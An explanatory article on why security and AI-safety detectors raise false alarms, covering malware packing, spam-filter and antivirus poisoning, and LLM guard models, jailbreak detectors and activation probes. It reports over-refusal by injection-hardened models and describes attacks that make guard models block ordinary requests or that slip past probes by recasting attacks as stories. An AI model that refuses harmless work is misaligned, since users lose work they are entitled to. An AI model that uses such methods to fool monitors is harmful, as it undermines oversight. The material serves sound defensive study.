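Suppose 1% of malicious files and 1% of harmless files have some feature, so the feature's weight is zero. Then attackers discover that it helps them hide, and soon half of all malicious files have it. The weight rises to log 50, or 3.9. In the bell-curve example, one point of score corresponds to 3 units of log-odds, so the new weight adds 1.3 points. If the feature is independent of everything else the detector measures, the share of harmless files with the feature that set off alarms rises from 1% to 15%.

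Harmless files without the feature become less suspicious, and the overall false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%. The scores of the other malicious files return to a mean of 3, which raises the detection rate to 82%. The update improves the detector on average but makes it much worse for a small group of users.

That calculation assumes the training data has the right proportion of harmless files with the feature. Suppose instead that the developer adds many new attacks but hardly any harmless files with the feature, so that the feature appears in 0.01% of the harmless training files rather than 1%. The feature's weight more than doubles, and the detector flags 70% of the harmless files that have it.

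Gibert, Totosis and colleagues deliberately produced this effect with *packers*, programs that compress or encrypt other programs, in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection* (2024). They started with 18,000 harmless and 18,000 malicious programs, all unpacked, and trained five kinds of detector after adding between 3,600 and 18,000 packed malicious programs. As they added more, the detectors caught more malware but also flagged more packed harmless software. When the researchers added packed harmless programs instead, the detectors raised fewer false alarms but missed more malware.

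Language models trained to resist attacks can also refuse harmless text that contains words common in attacks. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, often telling it to ignore its original task. *StruQ* and *SecAlign* train models to resist such attacks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested both methods on 61 harmless samples containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". Models trained with StruQ refused about 70% of the samples, including a manual's advice on how to ignore spaces when comparing files. Models trained with SecAlign refused 3% to 7% of the everyday samples but 45% to 65% of those that also concerned security. The percentages are rough because there were so few samples, but the gap between everyday and security samples is large.

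Attackers keep rewriting their programs to evade detection, and as a side effect, the malicious files in a training set tend to be newer than the harmless ones. Towards Data Science's *Covariate Shift in Malware Classification* points out that a detector can then learn to treat a recent timestamp as a sign of malware. Such a detector will do well on test files from the same collection but will flag harmless files on any computer that has just had a software update.

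Companies sometimes expect these false alarms. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of them as the company refined its classifiers "to respond to new threats". Later that month, Anthropic trained a classifier to stop a reported way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often.

### Tools and habits that attackers and honest users share

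Updates like these can cause false alarms when legitimate programs share the feature in question, and packing is a well-documented example. A packed program restores its original code in memory when it runs, so a detector that examines the file without running it gets mostly scrambled data. Attackers pack malware for that reason, but software companies also pack their products to prevent copying or save space.

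Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, found packing in 75% of the malicious files that a security company collected from its customers, and in up to half of the harmless ones. They trained a detector on 3,956 packed malicious programs and 3,956 unpacked harmless ones. It flagged 2.64% of new unpacked harmless programs but 23.40% of packed ones. If half of a company's harmless programs were packed, its overall false-alarm rate would be about 13%, rather than the less than 3% it would expect from a test on unpacked programs.

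Commercial products did even worse. In February 2019, the researchers used ten packers, each on 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs, and submitted the packed files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products. They looked at six products that use machine learning and do not run the files. The products' false-alarm rates ranged from 67% to 92%. For every product and packer, the detection rate was within two percentage points of the false-alarm rate, so an alarm was almost no evidence that a packed file was malicious. VirusTotal discourages people from using its results to compare products, but this finding applies to all six.

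Such mistakes can spread, because many researchers take their training labels from VirusTotal. Packed harmless programs then enter the training data as malware, and new detectors learn to flag them. If the test labels come from the same source, the resulting false alarms count as correct detections.

The false-alarm rate rises over time when packing becomes more common among harmless programs, or when an update gives packing more weight, not simply because honest companies pack their software. A detector can also flag packed software without having learned to associate packing with malware. Gibert and colleagues also trained detectors on data with no packed programs, harmless or malicious, so these detectors could not have learned that association. The best of them, a set of decision trees, flagged 0.3% of unpacked harmless programs, 27% of those packed with the common packer UPX, and all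 of those encrypted with a tool called Hyperion.

A developer who simply makes the detector trust whatever honest users do gives attackers something to copy. Computer games often hide their code to prevent cheating, which makes them resemble malware, so a detector that catches malware is likely to flag games too. Aghakhani and colleagues describe how researchers got known malware past the antivirus product Cylance by appending text from an online game.

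Raising the threshold may not help with such cases either. Raff and colleagues describe 58 harmless Microsoft Office files that repeatedly set off a commercial detector through several versions. Most came from two financial tools that many businesses relied on, and they contained long, complicated macros (small programs inside documents) that behaved much like malicious ones. Their scores ranged from near 0% to near 100%, so a threshold high enough to clear them all would have let almost every file through.

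With language models, honest users and attackers may ask for the same things in the same words. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* warns developers and security professionals that the company's monitors for suspicious activity may affect their work. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack. Neither source gives a false-alarm rate, but researchers have measured how detectors handle harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

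Harmless prompts that resemble attacks can trigger false alarms, but the rate varies widely between detectors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. A detector called Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while two other detectors flagged none. *SelfGuard* (2026) tested 218 harmless prompts that used role-play, which attackers often use to get around a model's training. A detector called JailDAM flagged 34% of them, and the paper's own detector, also called SelfGuard, flagged 7%. However, SelfGuard flagged 18% of harmless prompts that used alarming words.

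### Decoys and detectors of unusual inputs

Attackers can also send decoys, which are harmless inputs that score above the threshold. In the bell-curve example, 10,000 of these decoys would double the number of false alarms.

Operators who expect new kinds of attack may want a detector that doesn't depend on examples of old ones. Such a detector learns what harmless inputs look like and flags whatever is unusual. One common method, the *isolation forest*, repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and gives high scores to inputs that end up alone after a few splits. MTK, one of the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, scores prompts with an isolation forest, but it also uses examples of malicious prompts to compute its features.

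Harmless inputs can be unusual too. Suppose some feature of harmless inputs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A detector that flags any value more than 2.576 away from 0 has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the mean moves by 1 in either direction, the rate rises to 5.8%, and if it moves by 2, the rate rises to 28%.

A detector that has learned from past attacks that only high values are dangerous might flag values above 2.326. Its false-alarm rate rises to 9.2% if the mean of the harmless inputs rises by 1, and drops to 0.04% if the mean falls by 1.

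Real detectors measure many features, and most changes in harmless inputs are unrelated to attacks. A detector trained on both attacks and harmless inputs can learn to ignore features that don't help separate them, but one trained only on harmless inputs has no basis for learning which changes matter. It may flag an office's first order confirmations just because they are new.

These false alarms occur whether or not anyone is attacking at the time. Evasion contributes only by giving the operator a reason to choose such a detector. The problem also affects detectors that don't look for unusual inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues found that when thresholds were set on curated harmless prompts, several kinds of detector often exceeded their target false-alarm rates on real users' prompts.

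### Telling the routes apart

An operator who keeps the old version of the detector and a sample of old harmless inputs can test which part of the formula for *F* has changed. Running the current detector on the old inputs shows the effect of new scores or a new threshold. Running the old detector, at its old threshold, on current harmless inputs shows the effect of changes in the inputs. The timing of the false alarms and the kinds of input that trigger them can also help identify the cause.

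| Route | What the operator would observe |
|---|---|
| Fewer true alarms | The false-alarm rate is steady, but staff confirm fewer attacks. If attackers have improved their disguises, rather than gone away, victims may report attacks that the detector missed. |
| Lower threshold | False alarms jump on the day of the change, across all kinds of harmless input. In the bell-curve example, 95% of them score between the new threshold and the old one. |
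| Updated detector | False alarms jump on the day of the update and cluster on inputs with particular features. Old harmless inputs that used to pass now set off alarms. |
| Shared tools or habits | False alarms cluster on certain programs, professions or phrases. They increase as more honest users take up the tool or habit, even if nobody touches the detector. |
| Decoys | A burst of similar alarms comes from a few sources or from new accounts. The false-alarm rate for established users stays the same. |
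| Detector of unusual inputs | False alarms follow an ordinary event, such as a software update or a new group of customers, and the flagged inputs may resemble no known attack. |

Testing the new detector on old inputs and the old detector on new inputs can miss a problem that occurs only when both have changed. Suppose a developer trains a new detector on packed malware, and a year later software companies begin to pack their products. The new detector may raise no extra false alarms on the old, unpacked programs, and the old detector may not flag the packed ones. The false alarms then appear only when the new detector scans the packed programs.

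## Attacks designed to set off false alarms

Some attackers set off false alarms on purpose. They may hope to hide a real attack among false alarms, exhaust the staff who check them, block a competitor, or annoy people until they switch the detector off. In Barreno and colleagues' terms these are availability attacks, although some of them are meant to make a real attack easier. Attackers who disguise malware or reword prompts are instead trying to avoid detection, and any false alarms that follow are a side effect.

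These attackers can send decoys to a running detector or tamper with inputs that other people will send. If the detector learns from live data, they can also plant examples that change how it scores everyone's inputs.

### Flooding an intrusion detector

Snort is an open-source program that watches network traffic and raises an alarm when a packet, a small unit of data, matches one of its rules. Each rule describes a known attack. The rules are public, so anyone can write harmless packets that match them. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, built a tool that could set off nearly all of Snort's several hundred rules. They kept it private, but they knew of three similar tools, and the FBI had already issued warnings about the prospect of a public release. One of the three, Stick, could send 450 fake attacks from random addresses in two seconds.

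A flood like this works by using up the time of the people who read the alarms. If staff can check *k* alarms, chosen at random from *A* ordinary alarms and *d* decoys, the chance that they check any particular one is

$$\frac{k}{A + d}$$

The detector in the base-rate example raised 10,740 alarms. Staff with time to check 1,000 of them would have a 9.3% chance of checking any given real alarm. To cut that chance to 1%, an attacker would need about 89,000 decoys, which Stick could send in under seven minutes.

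Staff don't choose alarms at random, and a burst of that size is hard to miss. Patton and colleagues expected competent administrators to recognise Stick and find countermeasures. They worried more about less noticeable uses of the same technique. An attacker can use very few harmless packets to set off one particular alarm repeatedly, until the administrator investigates, finds nothing and starts to ignore it. The attacker then carries out the attack that the alarm was meant to catch. Attackers can also forge the source address to frame someone else, or plant enough false alarms to cast doubt on the detector's logs as evidence.

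Patton and colleagues tested Snort but did not study the people who read its alarms. Axelsson's evidence on operators came from outside computer security, and Raff and colleagues' figures show how many security alerts are false but not how false alerts affect analysts. None of this work establishes how many false alarms it takes before security analysts begin to overlook real ones, so the benefit to an attacker is plausible but hard to quantify.

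The flaw in Snort was partly fixable. Snort examined each packet separately, so it could treat a single packet as part of a connection that nobody had opened. Patton and colleagues proposed that detectors keep track of connections and check which side started them. Attackers would then have to open real connections, which is much harder with a forged address. The fix works less well for traffic that doesn't use connections. Patton and colleagues could not tell whether anyone was already flooding detectors in this way, but they thought it highly likely that someone would.

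### Getting a language model's users blocked

Many companies that offer language models screen each request with a separate *guard model*. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short pieces of text that would make a guard model reject any request containing them. Their program starts with an openly harmful prompt and changes it step by step, favouring versions that still trigger the guard but are shorter and less recognisably harmful. With full access to Llama Guard 3, which anyone can download, the program found strings of about 30 characters that blocked more than 97% of ordinary requests, including programming questions, maths problems and reading exercises.

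The attacker still has to get the string into someone else's requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploiting a security hole to alter the template that a user's software adds to each prompt, or tricking the user into installing a malicious template. An attacker with that access could often do more damage in other ways, though a few odd characters in a template are harder to notice than a crashing program.

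Attackers may find it easier to set off false alarms with images, because people often upload pictures they found online. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, imagine an attacker who posts ordinary photographs of pets or landscapes with changes too small to see. When someone later submits one to an image-editing service, the service blocks the request for violence or sexual content. The attacker doesn't know what text the user will send with the picture, so an image tuned to a few sample prompts may fail on others. Copying the internal representation of a single unsafe image also generalises badly, because the altered photograph picks up that image's peculiarities. Shi and colleagues instead move the photograph's representation towards those of many different unsafe images at once. Across four guard models and simulated users, the altered photographs set off false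 alarms 78% to 84% of the time.

Both of these high success rates apply to an attacker who has a copy of the guard model. That is realistic when a company uses a model that anyone can download, but the rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work against a private guard model that outsiders can only query.

Attackers have used a cruder version of the idea outside the laboratory. Anthropic published a test string that made Claude refuse to answer, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone who got the string into text Claude was reading could stop the model. Frichette cites malware that did this, and notes that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026. The string worked as Anthropic had designed it to, so the refusal was not a classifier's mistake, but it still blocked the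 user.

*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware that contains text on forbidden subjects. If a malware scanner passes the start of the file to a language model without marking it as untrusted, the model may refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. The request to analyse the file is harmless, so the refusal is a false alarm, and it causes the scanner to miss an attack. Scanning methods that don't rely on a language model still work.

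### Allergy attacks

In the early 2000s, computer worms spread too fast for people to respond, so researchers built systems that generated their own blocking rules. These systems monitored the network for suspicious traffic, extracted whatever text it had in common and blocked all traffic containing that text. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how an attacker could make such a system block harmless traffic on the network it protected. They called this an allergy attack because an allergy is also a defence reacting to something harmless.

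Chung and Mok demonstrated this kind of attack on a research system called Autograph. The attacker's machines first behave like a worm searching for victims, so Autograph treats their traffic as suspicious. They then repeatedly send text copied from a legitimate request, such as one for a page on the network's own website. Autograph finds the repeated text and writes a rule against it, and the network then blocks everyone who requests that page. Chung and Mok used only two attacking machines, and with suitable settings one round of traffic was very likely to be enough. An attacker could block a whole site this way or just a few pages.

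One defence is to test each new rule on stored normal traffic and discard any rule that blocks it. Chung and Mok argued that this would take too much memory and time. A year later they described two further attacks that got past this check and would block between 10% and 100% of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google. The check can catch a bad rule only if the stored traffic resembles the traffic that the rule will block. These attacks were demonstrations on research systems, not real incidents.

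### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

Spam filters that retrain on incoming mail have a similar weakness. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues exploited it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), using SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for instance weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker sends spam emails full of everyday words. These emails are correctly labelled as spam in the training data, so the attack doesn't depend on labelling mistakes. After retraining, the filter associates everyday words with spam and starts to block ordinary mail.

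Leaving out a small adjustment for rare words, SpamBayes scores each word *w* by

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

where $s_w$ is the fraction of spam messages that contain the word and $h_w$ is the fraction of legitimate ones. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "plumber" appears in 2 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, which makes a message look legitimate. After 101 attack emails containing the word, the score is 0.83. Very common words are harder to shift. One that appears in 10 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones goes only from 0.02 to 0.18. The attack therefore does most of its damage through the many moderately rare words that give a person's mail its character.

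Nelson and colleagues tried one version of the attack with all 98,568 words of an English dictionary and another with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet version worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. When its emails made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledged, because the attack emails were very long. By their count, 204 of them contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. At that rate, the 101 emails in the 1% attack would have supplied about three quarters of the words in the training data.

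They also designed a *focused attack* to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker fills attack emails with words that the bid is likely to contain, such as the names of the competitor's products and staff. In a test on 20 target messages, when the attacker guessed 30% of the words, 300 attack emails changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, either to spam or to "unsure".

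One defence was to train the filter with and without each new message and reject any message that made it noticeably worse. In a small test, this caught every dictionary-attack email without rejecting any ordinary spam. It could not detect the focused attack, which affects only a message that has not yet arrived.

Spammers do not seem to have taken up the idea, at least in its early years. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed earlier experiments. In a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, for example, padding spam with common words raised the false-alarm share from 16% to 33% in one test and from 6% to 16% in another. Graham-Cumming concluded that such poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". He also noted that companies selling other kinds of filter tended to say that poisoning worked, while those selling filters like SpamBayes said that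 it didn't. When Nelson and colleagues' paper came out, Mason (2008) told the SpamBayes mailing list, in a message headed *interesting paper*, that it was very similar to the 2004 report and that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. One possible reason is that every other spammer benefits from the work of the one who ruins a filter.

More recent experiments suggest that newer detectors have the same weakness. Kozák and Jureček adapted programs that disguise malware so that they instead make harmless software look malicious, for example by inserting pieces of malware into unused parts of a file. These altered harmless programs did more damage than altered malware when planted in a malware detector's training data. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on 20 examples, it refused 78% of ordinary requests. This attack requires some control over the fine-tuning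 data, which an attacker might get by offering a poisoned dataset for download.

### Sabotage of antivirus products

Antivirus companies have suffered the best-documented attacks of this kind. Jia and Batchelder (2013), of Microsoft, described one at an industry conference. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus product began flagging harmless files, affecting hundreds of thousands of customers. The company corrected the errors within eight hours and then looked for the cause. The day before, someone had fed its automated systems hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other companies used to recognise malware. Jia and Batchelder also found evidence of several other attacks on Microsoft and its competitors.

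Batchelder gave Reuters more details for *Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals* (2015). Customers had complained that the product was quarantining printer software. Someone had added bad code to a copy of a legitimate file. Microsoft's systems had classed the copy as malicious, and the product then quarantined the original because it looked so similar. Over the following months, his team found thousands of altered files. Avast found doctored network drivers. A former AVG executive described about four waves of bad samples a year for roughly four years, ending in early 2013.

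These attacks could spread because antivirus companies shared suspicious files and often trusted one another's verdicts. The Russian company Kaspersky Lab had demonstrated the problem in 2010. According to Reuters, Kaspersky told VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies were flagging them.

In Reuters' main story, two anonymous former Kaspersky employees accused the company itself of secretly tricking competitors into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They said its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying his software. In their account, staff studied how rival products worked, doctored common files to look infected and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal.

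Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied this on the day of the story, saying that it had "never conducted any secret campaign" of this kind and calling its accusers disgruntled. It described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment with 20 harmless files, and said that it had made the experiment public. It also said that it had been a victim of planted files in 2012. It repeated the denial two weeks later, when Reuters asked about emails from anonymous sources.

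Boris Sharov, the head of Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test. It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all products did. But Sharov was not convinced that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone.

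The attacks are well established, since several of the affected companies described them independently. It is uncertain who carried them out, because the broader accusation against Kaspersky rests on two anonymous sources, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the attack on Microsoft.

Other attacks may well have gone unrecognised. Security executives told Reuters that the damage was hard to assess, because antivirus products raise false alarms for many reasons and companies often correct an error after it has reached only a few customers. A false alarm caused by an attacker looks like any other until someone traces it to the doctored file.

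## False-alarm rates measured when the traffic changes

To find out how a change in traffic affects false alarms, researchers can leave a detector and its threshold alone and run it on two different sets of harmless inputs. Write *F*(*d*, *h*) for the false-alarm rate of a detector *d*, threshold included, on harmless inputs drawn from *h*. If the detector later becomes *d′* and the harmless inputs become *h′*, the total change has two parts:

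$$F(d',h') - F(d,h) = \big[F(d,h') - F(d,h)\big] + \big[F(d',h') - F(d,h')\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of new harmless inputs on the old detector. The second is the effect of the operator's changes to the detector, which may be a response to attackers. Researchers who keep the detector fixed measure only the first effect, so they can learn how much ordinary changes in traffic raise false alarms, but not how much an operator's reaction to attacks raises them.

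### From curated prompts to real users

Developers often set the thresholds of jailbreak detectors on curated collections of harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues tested how such detectors then perform on messages from real users. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then changed only the harmless prompts, replacing them with 500 from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of messages that people sent to chatbots.

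Four of the detectors examine the internal state of a language model as it reads a prompt. MTK compares the prompt with stored examples, and the linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. GradSafe uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the model's weights would affect its output, and HiddenDetect looks for internal signs of refusal. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, measures only how predictable the text is. The researchers tested all five with four openly available chat models. These are the false-alarm rates on ToxicChat, against a target of 5%:

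| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

A threshold based on 200 prompts can miss its target by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%, and most of the measured rates were higher than that, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat instead of Dolly, it raised fewer false alarms on real users' prompts, so the source of the prompts mattered, not just their number. Some of the "harmless" messages from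 real users may have been attacks, but removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak barely changed the results.

Part of the gap for MTK and the linear probe exists because their developers built both with harmless examples from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues excluded those exact prompts from the test, but other Dolly prompts still got unusually low scores, which produced a low threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no stored examples and still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat.

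Setting new thresholds on real users' prompts lowered MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detectors then missed many more attacks. MTK's average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2, and the linear probe's fell from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. With a stricter target of 1% false alarms, none of the four detectors that read a model's internal state caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Much of the apparent detection under the Dolly thresholds had depended on a false-alarm rate well above the target.

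Some attacks went almost undetected with the new threshold. One of them, SAA, ends a harmful request with text chosen to get past a model's safety training. MTK caught 0.2% of SAA prompts on Llama-3, although its AUROC for them was 0.918. On Llama-2 it caught 11.4% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Most of the SAA prompts had scores just below the threshold and close together, so a slight change in the threshold determined whether MTK caught nearly all of them or nearly none.

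### Teaching a detector about one attack

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer changes MTK's stored examples in response to SAA. MTK keeps 1,600 of these reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious. At each layer of the language model, it ranks the references by their similarity to the new prompt and finds the *k* nearest harmless ones. If $m_j$ malicious references rank ahead of the *j*-th harmless one, the average rank of those *k* harmless references is

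$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

This is lowest, at (*k* + 1)/2, when no malicious reference comes before any of them. MTK's isolation forest then flags prompts whose ranks across the layers are unusually high or low. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references nearby than ordinary harmless prompts did.

The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts shaped like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 references with ordinary malicious prompts. After each swap, they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold to give 5% false alarms. The table gives the detection rate for SAA and the average rate for the other eleven kinds of attack.

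| Model | SAA, control | SAA, new references | Others, control | Others, new references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the detector went from missing almost every SAA prompt to catching all of them, but it did six or seven percentage points worse on other attacks. On Llama-2, it did no worse on other attacks than the control. On Mistral, the change made the detector worse at everything, including SAA.

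This experiment changed the detector but not the traffic, so it relates to the second bracket of the formula. Because the researchers reset the threshold each time, any loss of performance could appear only as missed attacks. They did not measure false alarms at the old threshold. The figures are also averages over only three sets of references, but on Mistral the detection rate for SAA ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which random set was drawn.

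### Very long prompts

Prompts can also change in length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts only, then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), made by adding large amounts of code to ordinary coding requests. They lengthened attacks in much the same way but tested them separately, so the results show the effect on each class.

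A probe computes a value for each token and has to combine these values into one score. With $s_j$ for the value of token *j* and *n* for the number of tokens, two simple ways to do this are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \qquad\qquad \text{maximum} = \max_{j}\, s_j$$

Averaging token scores over a very long prompt dilutes one harmful sentence until it barely affects the result. Taking the maximum score avoids this, but each additional token is another chance for a false alarm.

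| Probe | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention (a weighted mean) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

The third probe takes the maximum of each of 20 learned quantities and adds them up. A simple model gives a feel for the jump in its false alarms. If a long prompt were equivalent to *k* independent short ones, any of which could set off the alarm, the rate would be

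$$F_{\text{long}} = 1 - (1 - F_{\text{short}})^k$$

A rise from 1.12% to 82.14% corresponds to a *k* of about 150. This is only a rough guide because neighbouring tokens are far from independent, but it shows how a low false-alarm rate per prompt can become useless when prompts get longer.

The first two probes raised fewer false alarms on long prompts than on short ones only because they rarely flagged long prompts at all. A developer who looked only at false alarms would have rated them best.

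Kramár and colleagues selected the fourth design for further study. It calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. A single odd token therefore affects the score less than it would with a plain maximum, and surrounding code doesn't dilute the effect of a harmful sentence, however much code there is.

Training on long prompts also reduced the attention probe's missed attacks on long prompts from 87.88% to 1.34%, while false alarms on those prompts rose from 0.0% to 1.17%. But it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations did not fit in processor memory and the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe did nearly as well without training on any long prompts. Its overall error, a weighted average over all the tests, was 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts.

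False alarms were also more common in longer conversations. A linear probe that takes the highest value of a moving average over the tokens flagged 17% of single harmless questions about cybersecurity but 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations on the subject. For the selected probe, the rates were 7% and 11%. The percentages imply a test of only 61 conversations, so the selected probe's increase could easily be chance.

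Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on separate data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. This choice produced false-alarm rates of around 1% on short prompts, though they had not set a target rate. The long prompts were artificial, and real users' long prompts may contain something other than code repositories.

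In the same study, the selected probe missed 8.58% of ordinary short attacks and 42.46% after Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as part of a story. Only the attacks changed, and the probe's false-alarm rate on short harmless prompts was 0.7% in both cases.

### When live traffic is easier than the calibration data

A change in harmless traffic can also lower the false-alarm rate. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe called ICP for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in their validation data, many of which resembled misuse. The probe flagged 5.44% of new harmless sessions from the same sources. It flagged only 18 (0.56%) of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another collection, SWE-chat, even though some sessions in that collection ran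 to about a million tokens.

Again, only the harmless inputs changed. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on easy prompts and tested them on harder ones, whereas Alfano and colleagues set theirs on difficult sessions and tested them on mostly routine programming. An operator whose users all resembled the SWE-chat programmers could have lowered ICP's threshold and caught more attacks while staying within the 5% limit.

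Security professionals would have seen a higher false-alarm rate. ICP flagged 5.73% of 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity. At a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, it flagged 2.00% of these requests but only 0.09% of the coding sessions.

The overall rate therefore depends on who is using the model. Suppose that a tenth of harmless traffic resembles the security requests and the rest resembles the coding sessions. The false-alarm rate is then

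$$0.1 \times 5.73\% + 0.9 \times 0.56\% \approx 1.1\%$$

If security work grows to half of the traffic, the rate rises to about 3.1%, even though neither group has changed its behaviour. This calculation is only an illustration, because it mixes single requests with whole sessions. But an operator who saw such a rise might well suspect attackers when the cause was a new group of customers.

The probe's design also mattered. An attention probe trained on the same data flagged 1.62% of the coding sessions at its own 5% setting, nearly three times as many as ICP. Three language models that Alfano and colleagues used as classifiers each flagged at most 0.09%, but they evaluated whole sessions, whereas the probes scored every token and had many more chances to raise an alarm.

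### Pixelated, noisy and snowy images

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of adversarial images that is trained only on harmless ones. The detector protects a neural network that classifies small photographs. It checks whether the network's early layers are consistent with its final ones, and whether the network's answer is unstable when the image changes slightly.

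Their rule for the threshold comes with a guarantee. Given *n* harmless images for calibration and a target rate α, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 5,000 images and a target of 5%, this is the 4,751st score. Averaged over possible calibration sets, a new harmless image will exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time, provided that the new image and the calibration images are *exchangeable*. In practice this means that they come from the same source and that nothing but chance decided which were used for calibration. In a test that met this condition, the detector flagged 279 of 5,000 new images, or 5.58%, which is within the range that chance would explain.

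Yun and colleagues then broke the condition by altering the harmless images, without any attack:

| Change to harmless images | False-alarm rate, old threshold | False-alarm rate, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

They set a new threshold for the last column, using images altered in the same way. This fixed the false alarms, but they didn't report matching detection rates, so the effect on missed attacks is unknown.

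The size of a change mattered as well as its type. In a separate test, random noise of up to 8/255 of the range of pixel values left the false-alarm rate at 4.46%, while noise four times as strong raised it to 17.51%. All of these false alarms were for images that the network still classified as before, because the researchers had discarded the rest.

A varied calibration set helps with changes that a developer can foresee. Yun and colleagues showed this with a related score, which compares each image with its unaltered original and so can't be used on live images. A threshold set only on noisy images flagged 66% of cropped images and 54% of mirrored ones. A threshold set on a mixture of all three kinds flagged between 4% and 6% of each and caught 88% of attacks. A threshold set only on cropped images caught 96% of attacks but flagged more than a fifth of the noisy and mirrored images.

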